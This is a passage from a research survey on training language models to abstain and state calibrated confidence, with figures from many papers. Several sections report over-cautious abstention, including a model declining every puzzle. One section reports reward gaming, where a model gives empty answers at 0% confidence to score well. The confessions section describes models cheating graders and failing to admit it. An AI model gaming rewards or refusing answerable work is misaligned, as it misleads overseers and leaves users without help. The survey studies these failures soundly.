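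Later tests such as AbstentionBench and AgentAbstain fill part of this gap by including requests that a model should fulfil. But their main scores depend on whether the model was right to decline, so a reply that tells the user what to do next scores no higher than one that just stops.

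## Fine-tuning models to decline what they do not know

A developer with an answer key, unlike someone writing a prompt, can find out which questions a particular model gets wrong. The developer can then fine-tune the model on data that pairs those questions with "I don't know" and the rest with ordinary answers.

### Turning graded answers into training examples

The developer samples several of the model's answers to each question and labels the question known if the share of correct answers reaches a chosen cut-off, and unknown otherwise. The developer then trains the model to answer known questions, usually with one of its own correct answers, and to say it doesn't know the answer to unknown ones. Reusing the model's own answers avoids training it on facts it doesn't know, which can lead it to make things up more often.

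Suppose three of the ten answers that Yang and colleagues sampled for a question are correct. Their four variants treat the question as follows:

| Variant | What the model learns to reply |
|---|---|
| ABSOLUTE | One of the correct answers, stated plainly, because 30% is above the cut-off of 10% |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | A correct answer, after a statement that the model is only about 30% confident |
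| CONFIDENCE-VERB | A correct answer, after a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this" |
| MULTISAMPLE | Ten separate examples, three with correct answers and seven with idk responses |

If all ten answers had been wrong, every variant would have taught the model to say that it couldn't answer.

MULTISAMPLE works like ABSOLUTE with a higher cut-off. A model that learned those ten examples perfectly would give the idk response 70% of the time when sampled, and nearly always when it picked its most likely reply, as in the tests. It should therefore decline most questions it gets right less than half the time, whereas ABSOLUTE trains it to answer any question it gets right at least one time in ten. This probably explains why MULTISAMPLE had both the highest prudence and the highest over-conservativeness on TriviaQA. Raising the cut-off for ABSOLUTE also increased both scores.

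Yang and colleagues trained the model on 8,000 TriviaQA questions from a pool in which it had answered half correctly and half incorrectly, so that it wouldn't learn to decline too often or too rarely. They kept the permission prompt during both training and testing, so their results compare the prompt alone with the prompt plus fine-tuning.

The advantage of fine-tuning also held for other sizes of LLaMA2-Chat. With the prompt alone, the 7-billion-parameter model declined 62% of the TriviaQA questions it couldn't answer and the 70-billion-parameter model only 18%, but d′ stayed between 0.65 and 0.75 at all three sizes tested. With CONFIDENCE-VERB, the models declined between 51% and 59% of the questions they couldn't answer, and d′ was about twice as high, at 1.4 to 1.5.

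### Helpfulness on other tasks

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the training made the model less helpful in general. They used 1,320 requests for things like summaries, code, stories and advice, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. The original 13-billion-parameter model averaged 8.62, while the versions trained with CONFIDENCE-VERB and MULTISAMPLE averaged 8.61 and 8.56. GPT-4's ratings for code fell from 6.11 to about 5.7 with both variants, but ratings from a second model, AUTO-J, showed no consistent drop.

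The researchers deliberately chose tasks unlike factual questions and left out the permission prompt. The ratings are decent evidence that the model didn't start declining to write stories, but they don't measure how users would feel when it declined a factual question it could have answered, which is where excessive caution would hurt most.

### Early comparisons with prompting

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used a simpler label in *R-Tuning*. They asked the model each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the target reply if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. Both kinds of example contained the correct answer, so the model was still trained to state facts it didn't know, but also to say it was unsure of them.

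R-Tuning compares its fine-tuning method with prompting on questions that nobody can answer, such as those about made-up concepts. When the prompt told the original LLaMA-13B that it could refuse, the model declined between 5% and 28% of the questions, depending on the dataset. After fine-tuning, it declined 96% to 98%. But a model that declined every question would have scored 100%, and the wording of unanswerable questions often shows that they have no answer.

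Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question and called a question known only if all ten were correct. The question with three correct answers would therefore get an idk response, as would one with nine. They tested a prompt and several kinds of training on LLaMA2-Chat-7B, and measured the truthful rate, which is the share of questions the model either answered correctly or declined when they were unknown. The figures are percentages of all questions, and the first row is calculated from the labels.

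| Method | TriviaQA, answered correctly | TriviaQA, rightly declined | TriviaQA, truthful rate | Natural Questions, truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining everything | 0 | 54.95 | 54.95 | 75.35 |
| Prompt | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 61.47 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 69.92 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 66.51 |

Fine-tuning alone made the model too cautious. It declined about 43% of the TriviaQA questions labelled known and gave fewer correct answers than the prompted model. For the preference training, the researchers ranked a correct answer above an idk response on known questions, and an idk response above a wrong answer on unknown ones. The resulting model did better than the prompted one on both counts, so the improvement can't have come just from abstaining more often.

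The results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, look much less impressive next to the first row. A program that always declined would have had a higher truthful rate than any of these methods. This is partly because the strict labels count declining as a success even on a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models to estimate how likely an answer was to be correct, rather than to say "I don't know". They had LLaMA-2 and Mistral models answer about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, graded the answers, and fine-tuned each model to predict the grade from the question and the answer. On a version of MMLU without answer choices, every fine-tuned model had a much higher AUROC than the best model prompted for its confidence.

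About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, and the gains became small after about 5,000. But on questions without answer choices, training a probe on the model's existing activations wasn't enough. The model itself had to be changed, which suggests that the training did more than uncover a signal that was already easy to read. The method also needs one copy of the model to answer and another to judge, and someone still has to choose the confidence threshold for withholding an answer.

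### Keeping unknown facts out of ordinary training

Developers can apply the same idea to the general examples that turn a base model into a chatbot. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) took 3,468 prompts and replies written by volunteers and removed the facts that the base model didn't know.

The main method, Recall Rewrite, uses a second model to split each reply into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or replaces it with an "I don't know" response if too little is left. For Qwen3-4B, the rewrites kept 79.4% of the factual claims.

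The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models to write 500 biographies and to describe 500 things and people mentioned in real chatbot conversations (the WildHalu test). They checked each claim against Wikipedia or web search results. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Test | Training replies | Requests declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
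|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Biographies | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |
| WildHalu | Original | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,500 |
| WildHalu | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,200 |

On the biographies, Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 unsupported claims and 2,500 supported ones, which is a good tradeoff for most purposes. On WildHalu, where the original model was right much more often, Recall Rewrite removed more supported claims (about 1,900) than unsupported ones (1,300).

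Long answers remain difficult. A biography mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so ideally the model would leave out only the doubtful ones. Instead, it declined to write half of the biographies, and 44% of the claims in the rest were unsupported.

A further experiment provides the best evidence that it matters whether training replies match what the model knows. Becker and colleagues made three training sets from the same prompts, each with 302 idk responses and 1,777 ordinary replies. They varied only which factual claims the ordinary replies kept. When the model knew all of those claims, it declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, it declined 13, and when it knew none, it declined four. The idk responses had little effect unless the ordinary replies stayed within what the model knew. The replies also differed somewhat in length between sets, and the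 researchers ran this test on only one model.

Recall Rewrite also made the model over-conservative. It raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 51% to 79% on a set where half the questions contained made-up concepts. But by calculation from the published scores, the share of answerable questions it declined also rose, from 24% to 47%, and d′ rose only from 0.7 to 0.9. On two similar sets, d′ stayed at about 1.0 on one and fell from 1.4 to 1.1 on the other. On these questions, the method mainly made the model abstain more often. The model also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which need little factual knowledge.

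When the question itself shows what is wrong, a model can learn to decline without training on its own knowledge. Li and Gu used a single maths problem with a missing premise to train Qwen3 models, in ten steps, to respond without the two-sentence abstention prompt as they would with it. The trained models did better than both prompted models and models trained on a thousand examples. They were no better at detecting missing premises internally, but after detecting one, they answered anyway almost ten times less often.

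### Conflicting and outdated labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, studied why this kind of fine-tuning makes models decline too often. They found that very similar questions often get opposite labels. If a model knows when one minor novelist was born but not another, fine-tuning trains it to answer the first question and decline the second. Because the questions are so similar, the model may end up declining both.

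They also found that labels go out of date during training. When they fine-tuned a LLaMA-3 model only on questions it already answered well, it improved on 69% of the MMLU questions to which it had previously given the correct answer a probability below 50%. Some of these improvements may have been too small to change the answer. But if the model starts getting a question right, an "unknown" label assigned before training teaches it to withhold a correct answer.

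Zhu and colleagues therefore first do a trial run of the training and drop the "unknown" questions on which the model improves. Of the rest, they keep the known questions the model is most certain about and the unknown ones it is least certain about. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also tries to reduce needless abstention by choosing examples according to the model's internal beliefs. Such filtering may have a drawback, because it can remove pairs of similar questions with opposite labels. These pairs are confusing, but a model can't get them right by judging the topic alone.

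Later training can also undo what a model has learned about abstaining. According to *SEAT* (2025), a LLaMA-3 model that normally declined questions about made-up people and companies answered them confidently after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts. The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models became less capable and gave fewer correct answers when they were trained first to refuse harmful requests and then to admit ignorance. The reverse order avoided this.

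### Transfer to new subjects and formats

Zhang and colleagues trained models on half of the subjects in a dataset and tested them on the other half. They compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning by average precision, which is higher when a model gets more answers right and is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On new subjects, R-Tuning scored higher in four of six comparisons, but the results varied a lot. On one dataset, it led by 77.3 to 64.1 for LLaMA-13B but trailed by 74.6 to 78.1 for LLaMA-7B.

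Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models did worse when the question format changed. They had been trained on questions without answer choices, and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the MULTISAMPLE variant declined only 9.5% of those the model couldn't answer. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the training data raised this to 79%, but the model then also declined 45% of the questions it had previously got right.

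Many of those 45% were probably lucky guesses. The original model got 47% of the questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed at random among the four options on the rest, about 37% of its correct answers were guesses, and an honest model should have declined those questions. On that assumption, most of the apparent over-conservativeness was justified. The added examples also raised d′ from 0.4 to 0.9, so the model became more selective as well as more cautious.

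Kapoor and colleagues' confidence estimates transferred better. They worked about equally well across subjects, including social sciences, which the training data hardly covered. They also transferred between multiple-choice and open questions, though less well from multiple-choice to open than the other way round.

### Do models learn what they know, or what looks hard?

A fine-tuned model could avoid many errors without any awareness of what it knows. If it learned that questions about minor novelists are usually answered "I don't know", it would decline them all, including the few it could answer. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that methods for predicting a model's errors rely heavily on such cues in the question. In one common dataset, LLaMA-3-8B got nearly everything right in some subjects and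 nearly everything wrong in others, so the subject alone predicts most of its errors. These cues tend to fail on new kinds of question.

Abstaining more often on harder questions is weak evidence that a model knows its limits. After the abstention training in *REIN* (2026), a model declined 3.2% of the easiest problems in a maths dataset and 31.8% of the hardest. *REIN* treats this as confirmation that the model is aware of its limits, but a model that only recognized hard-looking problems would produce the same pattern.

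Kapoor and colleagues tested whether their models had learned to judge answers or only to recognize hard questions. They kept the grades in their training data but replaced the model's answers with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the grade. The resulting estimates were about as good as those of a probe but much worse than those of a model trained on the real answers. Recognizing hard questions thus accounts for a good part of what the models learned, and judging whether the answer was right accounts for the rest. A model that has to choose between an answer and an idk response with its first few words can't judge its answer, because it hasn't written one yet.

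A model doesn't need self-knowledge to judge an answer either. Mistral 7B was better at predicting LLaMA-2 7B's errors than LLaMA-2 7B was. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) also trained two large models to predict from the question alone whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's predictions about Llama3-70B were right 78.2% of the time. However, Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well, and the comparison could hardly have revealed any self-knowledge.

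When models could read the answers, a small model trained on the records of eight models predicted Llama3.1-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for one trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record. Different models evidently get many of the same questions wrong.

Cheng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though they draw a different one. They also fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-7B on labels made for two other models, and its truthful rate fell from 74.75% with its own labels to 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan's. They conclude that a model needs its own labels. But the borrowed datasets contained more idk responses, which made the model decline more. Its d′, calculated from their figures, was 1.18 with its own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's. Most of the fall in truthful rate came from declining too often. The model learned which questions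 to decline almost as well from Mistral's labels as from its own, so much of what it learned must have been about the questions and not about itself.

Studies disagree about whether models can predict their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, given other models' past results, predicted those models better than they predicted themselves. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models. None of these studies tests knowledge of facts.

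A model can avoid many errors by declining questions that look hard, but this fails when two questions look equally hard and the model knows the answer to only one. A test built from such pairs, with the questions in each pair matched by how often other models answer them correctly, would show whether fine-tuning had taught a model anything about its own knowledge.

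## Rewards for abstaining and thresholds applied outside the model

When a developer fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know", the labels marking which questions it should decline can become wrong as the model learns. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the developer sets only the points for each kind of reply. If the model gets better at a question during training, answering it starts to earn more points than abstaining.

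### Three rewards compared

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right on one question and a 70% chance on another. A right-or-wrong reward gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. A three-way reward also deducts a point for a wrong answer, so an abstention, at 0, scores higher than a wrong answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a third design, called RLCR. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 with its answer, and the reward includes a penalty for miscalibration:

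reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the average points for each reply, with the best choice in bold.

| Reward | Reply | 30% question | 70% question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | Answer | **0.30** | **0.70** |
| | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Three-way | Answer | −0.40 | **0.40** |
| | Abstain | **0** | 0 |
| RLCR | Answer, stating the true chance | **0.09** | **0.49** |
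| | Answer, stating 100% | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| | No answer, stating 0% | 0 | 0 |

The model should answer both questions under the right-or-wrong reward, but only the second under the three-way reward. Under RLCR, it should answer both and state confidences of 30% and 70%.

If p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence, RLCR gives an average reward of p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, the reward is highest when q equals p. It is then p², so the model also gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. But the model never gains by abstaining, so a user or another program has to decide whether a stated confidence of, say, 30% is high enough to accept the answer.

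### Learning to abstain from a three-way reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with the three-way reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For each question, the training method samples a group of replies and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An abstention scores 0, so it is above the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. The model thus learns to abstain when its chance of answering correctly is below 50%, even though the prompt states no threshold.

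A right-or-wrong reward gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score. A group of responses with no correct answer therefore provides no training signal, and in any other group abstaining scores below the average. In the experiment, this reward soon reduced abstention to almost zero.

These percentages are Llama's averages on four sets of questions, answered without search results. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two columns.

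| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The model trained with the three-way reward abstained about as often as the fine-tuned model but gave far more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones, so the reward made it better at choosing which questions to answer. The fine-tuned model was a fairly weak baseline, though, because it was trained on reference answers instead of its own, which probably reduced its accuracy somewhat.

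The gains were also large with search results. On CRAG, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

Training with the three-way reward also transferred better to maths. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model trained this way declined 2.7% of the questions and got 84.6% right, while the fine-tuned model declined 91.3%. But on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four factual sets, both models trained with the three-way reward gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

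Wei and colleagues also tried giving −0.5 or 0.5 points for an abstention, which moves the threshold to 25% or 75%. The abstention rate on CRAG was 15.4% with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with 0 and 33.7% with 0.5. They conclude that 0 is best, but the score they use for the comparison also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counts as 0.5 instead, the version trained with that reward scores about 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the version trained with 0.

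### Larger penalties and collapse

A developer can raise the threshold above 50% by increasing the penalty for errors. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call this reinforced hesitation. They found that 11 leading models almost never abstained on school maths problems, even when the prompt set a 100-point penalty for an error. They then trained several small models, each with a different penalty.

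The table shows some of their results on harder maths problems with Qwen3.5-4B. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and always abstaining would score 0.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, error loses 1 | Score, error loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

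A penalty of 1 prevented about five errors for each correct answer lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 prevented another 3.5 errors per 100 problems but also eliminated about 25 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if errors do a lot of harm.

A model can stop answering altogether if the penalty is too large. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With penalties of 1 to 5, it mostly declined the hard puzzles and answered the easy ones, but with a penalty of 20 it declined them all.

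A penalty of 20 sets the threshold at 20/21, or about 95%. A model is rarely that reliable early in training, so abstaining earns more at first. Once the model abstains in every reply in a group, all the replies score 0 and none beats the average, so the model gets no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and proposes a fix.

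The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly ended up the same way. It declined 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but only 10% by step 300. Apparently it learned to abstain faster than it learned to solve puzzles, and it recovered once it could solve them well enough.

A bad grader can also make a model collapse into abstaining. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with a simple rule instead of a language model, their model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a grader rejects half of a model's correct answers, a model that is right 70% of the time appears to be right only 35% of the time, so abstaining earns more reward than answering.

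Developers can also use abstentions to decide when to retry. When the puzzle model with a penalty of 1 could retry each puzzle it declined, up to 64 attempts in all, its correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. So it could solve most of the puzzles it had declined. Retrying is less promising for a birthday the model never learned, since each attempt is another guess.

### Training one model for every threshold

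Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, and users may want different thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained one model on maths with penalties from 0 to 10, stating the penalty in the prompt each time. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained only with the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. The single model seems to have mostly learned to respond to the average penalty.

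Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a similar failure in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They picked a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt, and scored responses with the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold, including 0, where it should always have answered.

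Moon instead fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions to answer only if its P(True), adjusted to match its accuracy, was above a stated threshold of 50% or 90%. Moon then tested the model at thresholds it hadn't seen in training.

The model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, although it should answer more when the threshold is lower. It answered 4% at 60%, 1% at 75% and none at 90%. The examples for the 90% threshold may have been part of the problem, because only 3.3% of them showed the model answering.

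A second version, trained at four thresholds, was more consistent. It answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But at thresholds it hadn't seen in training, its decisions still matched the training rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighbouring one. It was also trained on 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

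The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At an unseen threshold of 75%, where an error loses three points, it scored 0.088 points per question, compared with −0.054 before training and 0 for always abstaining. Labels based on Qwen's own P(True) also led to better choices than labels from another model, which wasn't the case for OLMo 3. These results come from one training run tested on 500 questions, but they show that OLMo 3's failure isn't universal.

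*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a newer method, RLEC, which trains a model to adjust its decisions to a confidence target in the prompt, without any outside rule. If it works across models and wordings, the earlier failures would have come from the training methods rather than from limits of the models.

### When trained abstention depends on the prompt

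Even after training, whether a model answers can depend on wording that shouldn't affect how sure it needs to be, such as a request for a short reply. At a threshold of 75%, the OLMo 3 model trained at two thresholds answered 1% of questions, but this rose to 93–94% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. The rate for the version trained at four thresholds rose to 93%.

A missing instruction can have the same effect. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

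One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces. If the model never abstained on training prompts that lacked the instruction, there was no abstention to reward. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt. That would protect ordinary users, who are unlikely to write it themselves, but abstention would still depend on an instruction that someone might leave out or change.

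Models don't inevitably depend on an abstention prompt. Li and Gu's models no longer needed one after training, but their maths problems had a visible flaw.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR avoids the problem of following a threshold by leaving the decision to someone else. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions come with several paragraphs of text, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model had reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with a right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

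| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward stated over 90% confidence in nearly every answer, so its confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy, but its stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 points on the other datasets.

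On HotpotQA, token probabilities from the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's stated confidence, so RLCR may mostly have taught the model to express a signal that was already available. On the other datasets, token probabilities reached only 0.60, so RLCR added something beyond that signal.

Prompting improved calibration much less than RLCR training did. When the researchers asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without the analysis.

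A confidence reward that includes only a miscalibration penalty can teach a model to give answers that are sure to be wrong. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, loses 0.21 points on average, whereas an empty answer given with 0% confidence loses nothing. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but left it with zero accuracy.

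Adding a point for correct answers prevents this only if the penalty is small enough. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations of reward and penalty prevent deliberate errors. For example, if the squared penalty is doubled, an honest answer to the 30% question earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, so a deliberate error at 0% confidence, which earns 0, scores higher. RLCR uses the largest squared penalty that still prevents this.

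Logarithmic penalties are also unsafe because they grow without limit. Damani and colleagues saw a model exploit one only in an artificial guessing task, but Tan and colleagues found that models also exploit unsafe rewards on some practical datasets.

A safe reward can still favour caution, which a hospital might prefer. Tan and colleagues tested one under which a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.13 points if it states 90% instead of 70%, but only 0.05 if it states 50%. RLCR deducts 0.04 in both cases. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, such rewards tended to shift the models' confidence in the expected direction.

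Wu and colleagues arrived at the same reward as RLCR by another route. After failing to train a model with thresholds in the prompt, they asked it for its confidence and imagined applying every possible threshold to that number. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so that answering pays only when the model is more than t sure. If all thresholds are equally likely, a model that states confidence q earns on average

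2q − q² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one

which is exactly the RLCR formula. A model trained this way should therefore be useful at any threshold that someone later applies.

After training on maths, Qwen3-4B gained more from being able to abstain than GPT-5 did on BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems. The gain was measured as the improvement in the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. Its logarithm was 0.806 for Qwen3-4B and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 for Qwen3-4B and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 had no special training for this measure, so the result mainly shows that the training works on maths, the subject it covered.

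The trained model's calibration error on SimpleQA was also similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. But a model that gets almost every question wrong can achieve a similar calibration error by always stating very low confidence.

It isn't clear whether rewarding abstention or accurate confidence works better. Mohamadi and colleagues report that, whenever errors were penalized, their separately trained models scored higher than an RLCR-like model with a threshold applied to its confidence. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with an abstention reward had worse confidence estimates than RLCR. Each method did better at the task it was trained for. A developer who knows in advance how heavily to penalize errors can train a model for that penalty, but one whose users have different needs would probably find a confidence estimate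 more useful.

### Withholding answers from outside

The outside rule can also work without further training. The model answers every question. A program then estimates the chance that each answer is right and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the estimate is below the threshold. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check is similar, but it withholds answers when two attempts disagree.

Moon used P(True) to estimate the probability that an answer is right, then recalibrated the estimates with graded answers. An estimate of 95% becomes 60% if only 60% of the answers with that estimate are right. Raising the threshold can then never lead to more answers, because the program, rather than the model, applies it.

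The table compares this rule with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 small models from Moon's prompting experiments. As in Kalai and colleagues' rubric, an abstention earns t points. The last two columns show the points gained per question over always abstaining.

| Threshold | Answered, "I abstain" line | Answered, outside rule | Accuracy of answers, line | Accuracy of answers, rule | Gain, line | Gain, rule |
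|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

At a threshold of 50%, the outside rule scored 0.067 points more per question and was better for all 12 models. Most of the gain probably came from answering more questions, because when Moon made both methods answer the same number, there was no clear difference in how well they chose which questions to answer. A perfect choice would have gained 0.237 points, so the rule achieved less than half of the possible gain. At higher thresholds, the rule was hardly better than always abstaining.

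These results also depend on having graded answers to the same kind of question. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied the rule to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the model answered 29% of the questions and scored 0.071 points below the "I abstain" line. It would have scored higher by always abstaining. PopQA asks about more obscure subjects, so a P(True) that corresponded to 75% accuracy on TriviaQA probably corresponded to much lower accuracy there.

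In the opposite direction, the rule was too cautious but still beat the line by 0.104 points at a threshold of 50%. A developer who can't get graded answers from real use would therefore do better to recalibrate on questions that are too hard than on ones that are too easy.

The source of the graded answers matters more than their number. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%, 100 graded answers were too few for the rule to beat always abstaining, but 200 were enough. Without recalibration, the rule did much worse than always abstaining.

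Conformal methods for choosing the cut-off come with a mathematical guarantee. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied them to language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). Suppose a developer has 1,000 graded questions and wants wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions. One standard version picks the lowest cut-off that leaves no more than 49 wrong answers among the 1,000. The error rate on new questions will then average below 5%, however poor the confidence signal is.

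The guarantee requires the new questions to come from the same source as the graded ones, so it wouldn't have prevented the failure on PopQA. It also limits errors as a share of all questions, not just those the model answers, so a model that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong meets the 5% limit.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from the answer. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) describes training GPT-5 Thinking to follow its normal reply with a "confession", a second message that reports whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the first reply, so a model that guessed to earn a better score loses no reward by admitting it.

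The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as making up facts, ignoring instructions and trying to cheat the grader. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to admit must be higher.

A confession doesn't stop the model from guessing, and it doesn't help a user who sees only the first reply. A developer could use confessions to flag or withhold doubtful answers, as with a low P(True). But a model can confess only to what it recognizes. For example, if it is sure that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July, it can honestly report that it followed every instruction.
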